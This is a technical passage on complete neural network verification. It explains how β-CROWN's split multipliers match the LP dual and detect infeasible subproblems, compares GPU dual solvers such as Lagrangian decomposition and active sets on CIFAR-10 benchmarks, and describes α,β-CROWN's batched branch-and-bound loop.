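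Like CROWN, the pass starts from f = A⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ẑ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁾, where A⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᴸ⁾. It then replaces each ReLU in layer L − 1 with a line, collecting the slopes in a diagonal matrix D⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ and the intercepts in a constant.

| State of the neuron | Slope in D |
|---|---|
| Always active, or split as z ≥ 0 | 1 |
| Always inactive, or split as z ≤ 0 | 0 |
| Unstable, coefficient in A at least 0 | α |
| Unstable, coefficient in A below 0 | u/(u − l) |

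This gives f ≥ A⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾D⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + constant, and the pass now adds the term β⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ᵀS⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾.

For an input that satisfies the splits, the largest value the added term can take over all β ≥ 0 is 0, at β = 0. For an input that violates a split, the largest value is infinite, because the corresponding multiplier can grow without limit. Maximizing over β for each input and then minimizing over all inputs therefore gives the same result as minimizing over only the inputs that satisfy the splits. Swapping the order, so that one β is chosen first and the minimum is then taken over all inputs, cannot raise the result, since choosing β separately for each input gives a value at least as large as using a single β for all of them. This inequality, called *weak duality*, makes the bound sound.

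The pass then substitutes z⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ẑ⁽ᴸ⁻²⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾, which puts the bound back in its initial form one layer earlier. Repeating the steps gives the recursion

A⁽ⁱ⁾ = (A⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾D⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ + β⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾)W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾.

With every β at 0, this recursion is the same as CROWN's. An existing CROWN program needs only one extra addition after each ReLU layer, and the computation per pass grows with network size exactly as before. The sign of a neuron's coefficient in A determines whether its lower or upper line is used. In deep networks, that coefficient now includes the multipliers of later layers, so changing a later layer's β can switch an earlier neuron from one line to the other.

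When the recursion reaches the input, the bound for the subproblem is

max over β ≥ 0 of [ min over x in C of (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c ].

Without multipliers, the pass returns a and c. For each split neuron, P holds the coefficients and q the constant of its signed pre-activation, written as a linear function of the input. In the half of network A where z1 ≥ 0, a is (α2, 1 − α2), c is 0.5, the single column of P is (−1, −1) and q is 0.

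The inner minimum has a closed formula, as in CROWN. For a box centred on x0 with half-width ε, the quantity to maximize is

g(β) = −ε·‖a + Pβ‖₁ + (Pᵀx0 + q)·β + a·x0 + c,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. If C is a ball in another p-norm, the norm in the formula is the one whose exponent p′ satisfies 1/p + 1/p′ = 1, so a Euclidean ball keeps the Euclidean norm. As long as the lines in D stay the same, a + Pβ is linear in β, so g is concave and has no false peaks where gradient ascent could stop.

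The same derivation also works for linear constraints other than splits. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) uses it to assign multipliers to constraints that involve several neurons at once.

### The same value as the linear program

Wang and colleagues prove that if l and u stay fixed, the best α and β give exactly the minimum of the subproblem's LP, which has a triangle for each unsplit unstable neuron and includes every split as a constraint. The pass uses weak duality at every layer, which allows a gap between the two orders of minimizing and maximizing, but with the best α and β no loss builds up across layers.

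The proof uses the dual of the LP, an optimization problem whose variables are multipliers for the LP's constraints. These constraints are the network's equations, the sides of the box, the three sides of each triangle and the splits. The dual objective is a minimum over all values of z and ẑ, so it is minus infinity unless the total coefficient of each of these variables is 0. These conditions determine the multipliers of the network's equations one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. The conditions are the same as the backward pass's recursion, with the signs reversed.

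The parameters of the pass therefore correspond to variables of the dual. Each β is the multiplier of its split. For an unstable neuron with a positive coefficient A_j, the dual divides A_j between the two lower sides of the triangle, with weight μ on ẑ ≥ 0 and weight γ on ẑ ≥ z. The slope is γ's share of the total,

α = γ/(μ + γ).

This extends the match between α and the dual that Salman and colleagues had found for problems without splits.

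The best bound from the pass equals the dual's maximum. It is at least the maximum because an LP solver's best multipliers convert into an α and a β for which the pass returns the same value. It cannot exceed the maximum because every α and β that the pass can use correspond to permitted multipliers in the dual. By strong duality, the dual's maximum equals the LP's optimal value whenever the LP has a solution.

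The β multipliers make the bound from a fast pass as tight as the one from an LP solver that uses the same triangle relaxations. They cannot get past the convex relaxation barrier, which is why the bound on network B did not change.

### Empty subproblems and completeness

The multipliers also make it possible to detect contradictory splits without the LP solver that Xu and colleagues had needed. In their example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), plain propagation gave a bound of −1 when the first neuron was inactive and the second active. With multipliers, the bound becomes −x + β1·x − β2·x. Setting β1 = 1 and β2 = 0 makes it 0, the exact value of f at x = 0, which is the only input in this subproblem. The case with the first neuron active and the second inactive works the same way.

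When no input at all satisfies the splits, the multipliers can raise the bound as high as they like. Take a network on the same square whose first layer contains z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and a third neuron with pre-activation z4 = −x1 − 0.5. Suppose that a subproblem assumes all three to be active. The first two splits add up to 2·x1 ≥ 0, while the third requires x1 ≤ −0.5, so the subproblem is empty, even though any two of the three splits are compatible. Give the three splits the multipliers t, t and 2t. The terms that they add to the bound are

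−t(x1 + x2) − t(x1 − x2) − 2t(−x1 − 0.5) = t.

The terms that depend on the input cancel, and the bound rises by t. If the pass returned −7 without multipliers, any t above 7 makes the bound positive.

This always works for contradictory linear constraints on a box. Some nonnegative combination of the constraints adds a positive amount at every input in the box, so scaling up the combination raises the bound without limit. In LP terms, the primal is infeasible and the dual is unbounded. If the subproblem contains an input x, the bound stays at or below f(x), because every multiplier term is zero or negative there. The search therefore needs no separate test for empty subproblems. It already discards every subproblem with a positive bound, and discarding an empty one is correct.

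A contradiction can also show up before the search has split every neuron. Let f(x) = ReLU(z3) − 0.1, where z3, the second-layer neuron of network C, is never below 0.5. Suppose the search splits z3 before this is known. In the half with z3 ≤ 0, the ReLU is 0, so plain propagation gives a bound of −0.1 whatever the slopes are. Adding the term β·z3 makes the pass carry z3 back to the input. With both first-layer slopes at 1/2, the pass proves z3 ≥ 0.5, so the bound becomes −0.1 + 0.5β, which is positive for β above 0.2.

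This early detection works only if the relaxation rules out the split. If z3 is instead the output of network B, 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), it is still never below 0.5, but the triangle relaxations allow −0.5. The LP therefore has a solution with z3 ≤ 0, so its dual is bounded and no β can lift the bound above −0.1. The search has to split z1 and possibly z2 before the relaxation is tight enough for the multipliers to prove the split infeasible.

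Wang and colleagues' proof of completeness follows from these facts. Splitting all N unstable neurons in a network produces at most 2ᴺ subproblems. In each one, the network is linear and the splits are linear constraints on the input, so the LP is exact. With no slopes left to choose, the only free parameters are the multipliers. Because g is concave in them, gradient ascent with suitable steps converges to its maximum. That maximum equals the LP optimum, which is the exact minimum of f in the subproblem, or infinity if the subproblem is empty. The smallest of these values is the minimum of f over C, and the search never needs an LP solver.

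### What twenty gradient steps guarantee

The proof assumes that the ascent converges. For this, Wang and colleagues propose a *line search*, which adjusts the length of each step instead of using a preset one. Their experiments used a fixed 20 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent. The learning rate was 0.1 for the slopes and 0.05 for the multipliers, and both rates shrank by 2 percent per step. While a gradient keeps its sign, Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a multiplier that starts at 0 can't get much further than about 0.83 in 20 steps.

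This matters in the subproblem with three contradictory splits, where the third multiplier has to be 2t, so t can reach only about 0.4 in one round. A bound of −0.3 could become positive, but a bound of −1 could not, even though the subproblem is empty and the dual is unbounded. With a starting bound of −1, the search would keep the subproblem and split it again. All of its descendants are empty too, and the search has to discard each of them separately.

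Wang and colleagues note that the method cannot always detect an empty subproblem because of insufficient convergence. An undetected one leaves the overall lower bound too low, so the verifier may run out of time on a property that holds. The verifier remains sound because it cannot prove a false property.

The completeness theorem therefore assumes unlimited steps and memory. Wang and colleagues' published algorithm also stops when the number of open subproblems reaches a memory limit. They note that in most real cases the verifier finishes or times out before it has split every unstable neuron. A line search could guarantee convergence on a fully split subproblem, but earlier in the search the slopes and multipliers multiply one another in the bound, so g is not jointly concave in them and even a long ascent may stop below the LP's value.

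For most instances, the multipliers help by letting the verifier discard ordinary subproblems sooner. Wang and colleagues tested this by switching off parts of the optimization on 100 instances for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, without jointly optimizing l and u. On the Base network, six instances timed out when the search optimized only the slopes, four when it optimized only the multipliers, and three when it optimized both. The average times were 234, 174 and 140 seconds, respectively. If each timeout counts as the full hour, timeouts make up most of these averages, so the improvement comes from a few hard instances. The Wide network showed a similar pattern, with four, two and two timeouts. The Deep network had no timeouts and averaged between 5 and 6 seconds in all three settings, although the number of subproblems fell from 260 to 100.

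### Splits and the intermediate bounds

A split also restricts the range of other neurons, which could make their triangles smaller. In principle, β-CROWN can use this. To compute l for a hidden neuron, the pass treats that neuron's pre-activation as the output and gives the splits in earlier layers their own multipliers, separate from those in the final bound. But recomputing all the intermediate bounds at every subproblem takes too long. Zhou and colleagues report that it can take 10 seconds per subproblem for a network with 6,244 hidden neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 were unstable.

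A pass that starts at a neuron goes back only through earlier layers, so it also can't use a split in the neuron's own layer. Suppose the first layer of network A had another neuron, with pre-activation x1 + 0.5·x2. Its lower limit on the square is −1.5, and the pass would return the same value after the split x1 + x2 ≥ 0, even though the lowest value in that half is −0.5, at (−1, 1).

Zhou and colleagues' clipping routine closes this gap by turning each split into a linear constraint on the input and applying it to neurons in any layer. For a split z ≤ 0 in a deep layer, it uses the linear lower bound that an earlier pass found for z. If z ≥ a·x + c and z ≤ 0, then a·x + c ≤ 0 must hold. For one constraint, the best multiplier needs no gradient steps. In the example, the lower limit as a function of β is

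−|1 − β| − |0.5 − β|,

which is concave and made of straight pieces. It can bend only where a coefficient becomes 0, here at β = 0.5 and β = 1. The routine sorts these points and finds the one where the function stops rising, which gives −0.5. With n inputs this takes on the order of n·log n operations, and a GPU can do it for many neurons and subproblems at once.

With several constraints, the routine optimizes one multiplier at a time and keeps the others fixed, which is fast but can miss the best value. In the subproblem with the three contradictory splits, suppose the linear bound is a constant, −0.1. Raising any single multiplier from 0 lowers this bound, so the routine leaves all three at 0, but raising them together in the ratio 1:1:2 would increase the bound without limit. The routine's quick preliminary test also misses the contradiction, because it checks one constraint at a time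 and each of the three can hold on its own.

A faster version of clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every input a constraint allows, then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds over that box. This takes 0.3 seconds on the network where a full pass could take 10. How much it helps depends on the direction of the constraint. The split −x1 − 0.5 ≥ 0 cuts the square to a quarter of its area, while x1 + x2 ≥ 0 leaves it unchanged, because the half that remains still touches all four sides.

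## Other dual solvers on GPUs and the test that compared them

β-CROWN was one of several methods from 2020 and 2021 for bounding subproblems on a GPU without an LP solver. Its rivals also attach multipliers to constraints and raise the bound by gradient ascent. By weak duality every step gives a valid bound, so they too can stop at any time. They differ from β-CROWN in which constraints receive multipliers, and one of them uses a tighter relaxation than the triangle.

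### Lagrangian decomposition

In the LP over the triangles, each pre-activation z has two roles. It is the output of one layer's weights and the input of a ReLU, and this double role ties all the layers into one large problem. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, cut the tie by giving each z two copies. The copy z_A belongs to the weights that compute it, and the copy z_B belongs to the triangle that it enters. A constraint z_A = z_B keeps the problem the same. The method then moves these constraints into the objective with multipliers ρ, which may have either sign, so the function to minimize becomes

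f + Σ ρ·(z_B − z_A).

The layers' problems are now independent, and each has a closed-form solution. The input problem minimizes a linear function over a box, as in CROWN. The problem for an unstable neuron minimizes a linear function over a triangle. The minimum is always at a corner, so the solver evaluates (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) and keeps the lowest value. A GPU can do this for all neurons and many subproblems at once. The separate problems usually give the two copies different values. The difference z_B − z_A is the gradient of the bound with respect to ρ, so each ascent step increases the penalty on the disagreement.

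Take network A again, with multipliers ρ1 and ρ2 for its two unstable neurons. (The always-active neuron that carries −x1 has a multiplier too, fixed here at its best value, 1.) Each triangle problem minimizes ρ·z + ẑ, which is −2ρ, 0 and 2ρ + 2 at the three corners. While ρ stays between −1 and 0, the lowest of these is 0, and adding the minimum of the input problem gives the bound

0.5 − |1 + ρ1 + ρ2| − |ρ1 − ρ2|.

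With ρ = −α, this is the function that gradient ascent on the slopes maximized, and the ascent follows the same path. At ρ1 = ρ2 = −1, the input problem has a minimum at x1 = −1, x2 = 0, where both copies z_A are −1. Both triangle problems have a minimum at the corner (0, 0). The copies differ by 1, so a step of 0.1 moves both multipliers to −0.9, and the bound rises from −0.5 to −0.3.

A split does not require an extra multiplier. In the half of network A with z1 ≥ 0, the copy z_B ranges only from 0 to 2, and the triangle shrinks to the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The neuron's problem then contributes 0 for every ρ1 ≥ −1. In β-CROWN's notation, ρ1 = β − 1, so this condition is the same as β ≥ 0.

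De Palma, Bunel and colleagues built a complete verifier, BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound), around this method in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021). They prove that the method's best bound equals the LP's value, the same limit β-CROWN has when l and u are fixed. They also prove that one backward pass can find multipliers that reproduce any CROWN-style bound, so the ascent can start from CROWN's result. BaDNB's preferred solver adds a penalty on the squared difference between the copies, which lets it compute the best step length by formula. On average, it gave tighter bounds than plain gradient ascent in the same time.

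The drawback is that the method needs many steps. In De Palma and colleagues' test of single bounds, the dual solvers took about a thousand times as long as CROWN. Wang and colleagues estimate that the method typically needs hundreds of iterations to come close to the LP's value, whereas β-CROWN ran for 20. They add that the method cannot easily optimize the intermediate bounds at the same time.

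### Active sets

Lagrangian decomposition is still limited by the convex relaxation barrier, so it cannot prove network B without splits. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) used a relaxation that Anderson and colleagues published in 2020. Like the method in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, it relaxes each neuron over its inputs instead of over z.

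Suppose a neuron has inputs x_i with weights w_i and a bias b, and let δ be the variable from the MIP encoding, relaxed to any value from 0 to 1. Let p_i and q_i be the ends of input i's range at which w_i·x_i is smallest and largest. For every subset I of the inputs, the relaxation includes the inequality

ẑ ≤ Σ_{i in I} w_i·(x_i − p_i·(1 − δ)) + Σ_{i not in I} w_i·q_i·δ + b·δ.

If I is empty, the inequality becomes ẑ ≤ u·δ, and if I contains every input, it becomes ẑ ≤ z − l·(1 − δ), with l and u from interval arithmetic. These two upper limits produce the triangle. The other subsets give new inequalities. For the neuron z1 = x1 + x2 of network B, the subset {x2} gives ẑ ≤ x2 + (1 − δ) + δ = 1 + x2, one of the two inequalities that earlier gave the network's exact minimum.

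The difficulty is that a neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets, each with its own inequality. In one of the networks in the test below, some neurons have 1,024 inputs and therefore about 10³⁰⁸ inequalities each. But a solver can find the most violated one in a single pass over the inputs, because it can compare each input's two terms separately and take the smaller. At the point where the triangle relaxation of network B goes wrong, x1 = 1, x2 = 0, ẑ = 1.5 and δ = 3/4. The term for x1 is 1.25 inside I and 0.75 outside, and the term for x2 is 0.25 inside and 0.75 outside. The most violated inequality is therefore the one for I = {x2}, which is ẑ ≤ 1, and the relaxed value exceeds this limit by 0.5.

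The *active set* solver gives each inequality a multiplier but keeps all but a few at 0, which is sound because 0 is a permitted value. It starts with the triangle's inequalities and runs a fixed number of ascent steps. It then finds each neuron's most violated inequality at the current minimizer, adds the corresponding multipliers to the set and continues. A classical cutting-plane method solves each LP to optimality before adding inequalities, but De Palma and colleagues found no theoretical reason to wait.

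Memory use and time per step grow in proportion to the size of the active set, so the available memory limits how tight the bound can become. The same paper introduces a second solver that stores only sums over the multipliers and caps their total for each neuron. Its memory use does not grow with the number of inequalities, but the cap can loosen the bound. Both solvers keep each neuron's intermediate bounds in the relaxation. Without them, the relaxation can be looser than the triangle relaxation despite its many extra inequalities.

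### Three networks, one hour per property

By 2021 most of these verifiers had published times on the same benchmark, and Wang and colleagues collected those times alongside their own. The benchmark has 100 properties for each of the Base, Wide and Deep networks, again with a limit of one hour per property. Each property specifies an image, a wrong class and a perturbation radius ε. Lu and Kumar, who built the set, chose each radius by binary search so that BaBSR, the LP-based search, needed a certain amount of work. De Palma and colleagues point out in the BaDNB paper that this leaves out properties that every verifier proves easily and properties that hardly any verifier can settle.

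The table gives the average time in seconds, with the share of timeouts in brackets. In the method names, BaBSR and FSB are the rules for choosing which neuron to split. ERAN is a toolbox that combines propagated bounds with LP and MIP solvers.

| Method | Base | Subproblems, Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with LP bounds | 2,368 (36%) | 1,021 | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
| ERAN | 806 (5%) | not given | 632 (9%) | 546 (0%) |
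| Lagrangian decomposition, BaBSR | 808 (20%) | 195,480 | 506 (10%) | 266 (4%) |
| Fast and Complete | 695 (17%) | 119,523 | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| Active sets, BaBSR | 382 (7%) | 12,005 | 166 (3%) | 190 (2%) |
| BaDNB (decomposition, FSB) | 309 (7%) | 38,239 | 166 (4%) | 10.5 (0%) |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 (6%) | 509,609 | 118 (3%) | 6.1 (0%) |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 (3%) | 208,018 | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

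β-CROWN with FSB had the lowest average time on all three networks. If a timeout counts as the full hour, its three timeouts on Base account for 108 of the 118 seconds, and the 97 properties that it settled took about 10 seconds each. The same calculation gives about 62 seconds for the 93 properties that BaDNB settled. The order also depends on the measure. ERAN was much slower than BaDNB on Base but timed out on fewer properties.

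These times come from different machines. Wang and colleagues took the ERAN figures from the 2020 competition report, and the developers of each of the other methods measured their own. β-CROWN ran on an Nvidia RTX 3090, for example, and BaDNB on an older Titan Xp. When De Palma and colleagues reran the LP-based search (the BaBSR row) for the BaDNB paper, they solved LPs in parallel on six processor cores and used a GPU for the branching and the intermediate bounds. The average on Base fell from 2,368 to 1,352 seconds and the timeouts from 36 to 25 percent, and on Deep the average fell from 2,751 to 783 seconds. Different hardware and a better implementation made the same algorithm up to 3.5 times faster. The gap between active sets and BaDNB on Base is far smaller than that, so it is weak evidence of which algorithm is better. The gap between β-CROWN and the LP-based search is too large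 for hardware and implementation to explain, since β-CROWN with FSB is still 11 times faster on Base than the improved rerun.

Wang and colleagues tested their own code with the β multipliers switched off and everything else unchanged, and the average time on Base rose from 118 to 164 seconds. That version is close in principle to *Fast and Complete*, for which Xu and colleagues had reported 695 seconds. Most of the difference between 695 and 118 seconds must therefore come from changes other than the β multipliers, such as the split rule, the larger number of separate slopes, the implementation and the GPU.

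### Cheap bounds against tight ones

Active sets and β-CROWN both used BaBSR's split rule, and active sets had the tighter relaxation. β-CROWN nevertheless took 226 seconds on Base against 382 for active sets, and it examined 42 times as many subproblems. This suggests that a looser bound can lead to faster verification if it is quick enough to compute that the search can make up the difference by splitting. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra computation of active sets cancels out their advantage in most settings. They also note that active sets need a specially written convolution routine to run efficiently.

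The test in the BaDNB paper is cleaner because De Palma and colleagues changed only the bounding method inside one search and kept the split rule the same. The results on Base were as follows.

| Bounding method | Average time (s) | Subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast propagation, no optimization | 2,418 | 725,628 | 66% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 809 | 166,478 | 20% |
| LP solver | 1,352 | 7,014 | 25% |

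The fastest bound to compute examined the most subproblems but performed worst, timing out on 84 percent of the properties on the Wide network. De Palma and colleagues attribute this partly to fast propagation being unable to pass multipliers from a subproblem to its children, so each bound is computed from scratch. Fast propagation also ignores the split constraints. Faster bounding helped only when the bounds improved enough with each split.

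Computing the intermediate bounds less often did make the search faster. When BaDNB's developers computed l and u only once, at the start, instead of after every split, the average number of subproblems on Base rose from 56,824 to 97,219, but the time fell from 385 to 329 seconds. On Wide, the number of subproblems almost tripled, and the search was still 7 percent faster. For the final bound, they chose to do more computation per subproblem. BaDNB estimates how much the next split would raise the bound and how much extra ascent steps would raise it in the same computing time, and it runs more steps once they would raise it more. This usually happens deeper in the search, where each split helps less. This rule cut the average time on Wide from 230 to 166 seconds.

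A tighter relaxation can also save more time than it adds. With BaBSR's split rule, active sets examined a sixteenth as many subproblems as Lagrangian decomposition on Base and took less than half as long. They were also faster on Wide and Deep. These figures come from largely the same research group, so the comparison is probably fairer than most in the table.

On Deep, β-CROWN won while examining fewer subproblems, an average of 205 with BaBSR's rule against 2,492 for active sets. This is probably because it optimizes l and u together with the final bound before the search begins, which makes the triangles smaller. A run on a single processor core also suggests that β-CROWN did not depend on examining more subproblems. With FSB on Base, it examined only 7,886 per property, fewer than active sets did on a GPU, and still averaged 249 seconds with 4 percent timeouts. The GPU let it examine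 26 times as many subproblems, but the average time only halved, largely because three properties still timed out. The lesson therefore holds for β-CROWN against a relaxation that takes more computation, but β-CROWN's bound was quick to compute without being especially loose.

### Stopping the search early

A branch-and-bound search that stops early can also serve as an incomplete verifier, because the lowest bound among the remaining subproblems is still a valid lower bound on f over the whole region C. Wang and colleagues used early stopping to compare β-CROWN with SDP-FO, a 2020 verifier based on *semidefinite programming*. Semidefinite relaxations use a matrix that represents products of pairs of neuron values, so they can capture relations between neurons that separate triangle relaxations miss. They are often much tighter but take much more computation. SDP-FO needs two to three hours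 on a GPU for a single property.

The comparison used the same seven networks as Wang and colleagues' measurements without branching, all trained on adversarial examples but not for easy verification. On the MNIST network CNN-A-Adv, with ε = 0.3, β-CROWN reached a verified accuracy of 70.5 percent in an average of 21 seconds per image, while SDP-FO reached 43.4 percent and took more than 20 hours per image. Attacks showed that verified accuracy could not exceed 76.5 percent. Other searches with a three-minute limit also beat SDP-FO on this network, with active sets reaching 63 percent and β-CROWN's code without the β multipliers reaching 66 percent. Joint optimization without branching had reached only 14 percent, so splitting accounted for most of the improvement.

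Wang and colleagues copied SDP-FO's accuracy figures from its paper because rerunning it would have taken about 5,400 GPU-hours. They tested β-CROWN on 200 images, which makes every percentage a multiple of 0.5, so SDP-FO's 43.4 percent must come from a different sample. The 27-point gap between the methods is too large for the difference in samples to matter. They also compared the two methods' bounds directly on 100 images for each of two networks. β-CROWN's bounds were tighter every time, after 3 minutes compared with an average of 178 minutes for SDP-FO.

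On the six CIFAR-10 networks, β-CROWN's lead ranged from 1.9 to 13.7 points. The smallest lead was on CNN-A-Mix, where β-CROWN verified 41.5 percent and SDP-FO verified 39.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance with samples of this size. On that network, active sets verified only 30 percent and β-CROWN's code without the multipliers verified 33 percent, so stopping early did not always make up for a looser relaxation. These results are from 2021, and the annual competition has since tested newer versions of several of these tools on common hardware.

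## Running the search in batches on a GPU

α,β-CROWN runs up to four stages in order: an attack that looks for a counterexample, α-CROWN on the whole instance, a mixed-integer solver if the network is small, and the batched search. It stops as soon as one stage resolves the instance, so the search runs only on instances that the quicker stages leave unresolved.

### The stages before the search

The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from random inputs in C, moves each one in small steps that lower f, and puts any input that leaves C back inside. If it reaches an input with f(x) ≤ 0, the run ends with a counterexample. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial co-written by the tool's lead developer, describes a usual pipeline that starts with the attack. Bounds cannot prove a false property, so any time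 spent on them before finding a counterexample is wasted. If the attack fails, the property may still be false, so the run continues.

The second stage runs CROWN on the whole instance and then optimizes the slopes. According to MathWorks' documentation page *networkVerificationOptions*, the attack in MATLAB's interface to the tool makes 100 steps from each of 64 starting points by default. α-CROWN then makes up to 100 gradient steps and stops early after 10 steps without improvement. For an image with ten possible labels, one run can bound all nine margins together, with a row of coefficients for each.

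In the page's example, these stages settle 17 of 20 images of handwritten digits when each pixel can change by up to 0.01. The example switches the search off and uses plain CROWN without optimized slopes. The result is 13 violated properties, 4 verified and 3 unproven, so only three images would need a search.

For small networks the developers add a MIP solver, according to their entry in the competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The solver can take over the whole instance, using the l and u from α-CROWN in its encoding. Tight values of l and u fix many of the integer variables in advance. The solver can instead compute tighter l and u for the search, as Wang and colleagues did for their small fully connected networks.

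The second job gets past the convex relaxation barrier. If a second-layer neuron z3 computes the output of network B, the triangle relaxations give l = −0.5. A MIP solver represents the two ReLUs exactly and finds the true lower limit, 0.5, so z3 needs no triangle. The solver can be stopped early, because it runs its own branch-and-bound search and has a proved limit at any time. But computing each limit is a hard problem in itself, and Wang and colleagues note that the approach does not scale beyond very small networks. They ran it on 16 CPU threads, using a part of the machine that the GPU search leaves idle.

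### The loop

The search keeps a pool of open subproblems and processes up to n of them per round. The algorithm below is a simplified version of the one in the β-CROWN paper, where η is the largest pool size that memory allows.

```
pool ← the original instance, with l, u and α from the α-CROWN stage
while the pool is not empty:
    if time has run out or the pool holds more than η subproblems:
        return "unknown"
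    remove up to n subproblems from the pool
    choose one unstable neuron to split in each
    create two children of each: one with z ≥ 0, one with z ≤ 0
    repeat a fixed number of times, for all children at once:
        run a backward pass to get every child's lower bound
        take a gradient step in α and β
        reset α to the range 0 to 1 and β to at least 0
    run the network on the input that minimizes each child's linear bound
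    if any output is 0 or less:
        return that input as a counterexample
    discard the children whose lower bound is positive
    put the other children back in the pool
return "the property holds"
```

The search chooses which neuron to split with a rule such as BaBSR or FSB, applied to all n subproblems in parallel. Testing for a counterexample takes one forward pass of the network per child. The tested input may violate the child's splits, but it lies in C, so it is a counterexample if the network's output is 0 or less.

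The program computes the gradients for the whole batch at once by adding up the lower bounds of all children and using PyTorch to differentiate the sum. Each child has its own α and β, which do not affect any other child's bound, so differentiating the sum gives each child the same gradient as differentiating its bound alone.

For networks with few inputs, the same loop can split the input box instead of the neurons. Each split halves a box, and a new CROWN pass over each half tightens the bounds of every neuron. Li and colleagues describe runs that process tens of thousands of boxes at once and repeat the attack inside them, since a counterexample may be easier to find in a small box. When a specification requires several conditions to hold at the same time, the tool puts each one in the pool as a separate subproblem.

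### What a child inherits

The list of splits is the one thing that a subproblem must carry. The other quantities differ in whether the search recomputes them.

| Quantity | In a child |
|---|---|
| Splits | The parent's list plus one |
| l and u of the neuron just split | 0 replaces l or u |
| l and u of all other neurons | Unchanged since the start of the search |
| α and β | Optimized again in every round |
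| Lower bound on f | Computed again in every round |

The third row is the main compromise made for speed. Zhou and colleagues report that a full update takes 10 seconds per subproblem, so an hour would cover only 360 subproblems of a network the size of Wide. β-CROWN, which left most bounds unchanged, took about half a millisecond per subproblem on Wide.

Keeping the old bounds after a split makes the relaxation looser. In the earlier example, the neuron x1 + 0.5·x2 keeps its bounds of −1.5 and 1.5 after the split x1 + x2 ≥ 0, so at z = 0 its triangle still allows a ReLU value of 0.75, where the true value is 0. With the true lower limit of −0.5, the triangle would allow at most 0.375. The multipliers can recover some of the lost tightness in the final bound, but each later subproblem starts from the same loose triangles.

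Any permitted values of α and β give sound bounds, so a child can start with its parent's values and set the new multiplier to 0. The β-CROWN paper does not specify the starting values, but the defaults in the MathWorks interface suggest that the slopes (α) carry over. The learning rate for α drops from 0.1 in the α-CROWN stage to 0.01 in the search. Over the default 50 steps, with the rate shrinking by 2 percent per step, a slope can move by only about 0.3, which is enough to adjust a good slope but not to find one from scratch.

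A child that inherits its parent's values may still start below its parent's bound, as the split of network A showed. The parent's bound also holds for the child, because the child's inputs are a subset of the parent's, so a search can always keep the larger of the two bounds.

### Two thousand subproblems a second

Quick but loose bounds help only if the search processes its subproblems fast enough. The published averages for the Base network allow a comparison of searches that all use BaBSR's split rule.

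| Search on Base | Subproblems | Seconds | Subproblems per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP-based, first published times | 1,021 | 2,368 | 0.43 |
| LP-based, rerun by De Palma and colleagues | 7,014 | 1,352 | 5.2 |
| β-CROWN on a GPU | 509,608 | 226 | 2,250 |

β-CROWN got through subproblems about 5,200 times as fast as the first LP-based search. A search that is 5,200 times as fast can afford about 12 extra levels of splits in every branch before it loses its advantage. Here it examined 499 times as many subproblems, about nine levels' worth, and finished in a tenth of the time. Against the improved rerun the speed ratio is still about 430.

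All three averages include runs that hit the one-hour limit. Six of the 100 β-CROWN runs timed out. If each counts as 3,600 seconds, they account for 96 percent of the total time, and the 94 settled properties took about 11 seconds each. The rate of 2,250 therefore mostly reflects the six runs that timed out. It measures how fast the search runs once it has many open subproblems, and the count of 509,608 is a poor guide to how many subproblems a proof needs.

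The GPU accounts for only part of the speed. With FSB on Base, β-CROWN examined about 32 subproblems per second on a single core and 1,760 on the GPU, about 55 times as many. Even on a single core, it was about six times as fast as the rerun LP search, which used six cores and some help from a GPU. That factor is only approximate because the split rules differ. Going from one core to 16 reduced the average time only from 249 to 223 seconds. Wang and colleagues suggest that PyTorch's implementation may limit the gain from extra cores.

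### Where batching loses its advantage

The rate drops sharply when the search is small. On the Deep network with FSB, an average run examined 41 subproblems in 5.7 seconds, or about 7 per second, compared with 1,760 per second on Base with the same GPU. The batch could hold 1,024 subproblems, and the run probably spent most of its time computing the initial bounds. The GPU was still eight times as fast as one core, because the matrix products within a single pass also run in parallel.

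A search usually can't fill its first batches. The pool starts with one subproblem and at most doubles each round, so with n = 1,024 subproblems per batch, filling one takes at least ten rounds. Those ten rounds bound at most 2,046 children in total, slightly fewer than the 2,048 in a single full round. A round with two children can take almost as long as a full one because both run the same number of gradient steps in sequence. A search could instead split ten neurons at once and create all 1,024 combinations immediately, but it would have to choose all ten before seeing how any split affected the bounds. Specifications with several conditions fill batches sooner because they put several subproblems in the pool from the start.

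GPU memory limits how large a batch can be. On a 24 GB card, Wang and colleagues used batches of 4,096 subproblems for some small CIFAR-10 networks, 256 for larger ones, and only 8 for a residual network. Network size alone does not explain these settings. The convolutional network ConvBig ran with 1,024 subproblems per batch on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, although the two versions have the same layers apart from the image dimensions. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

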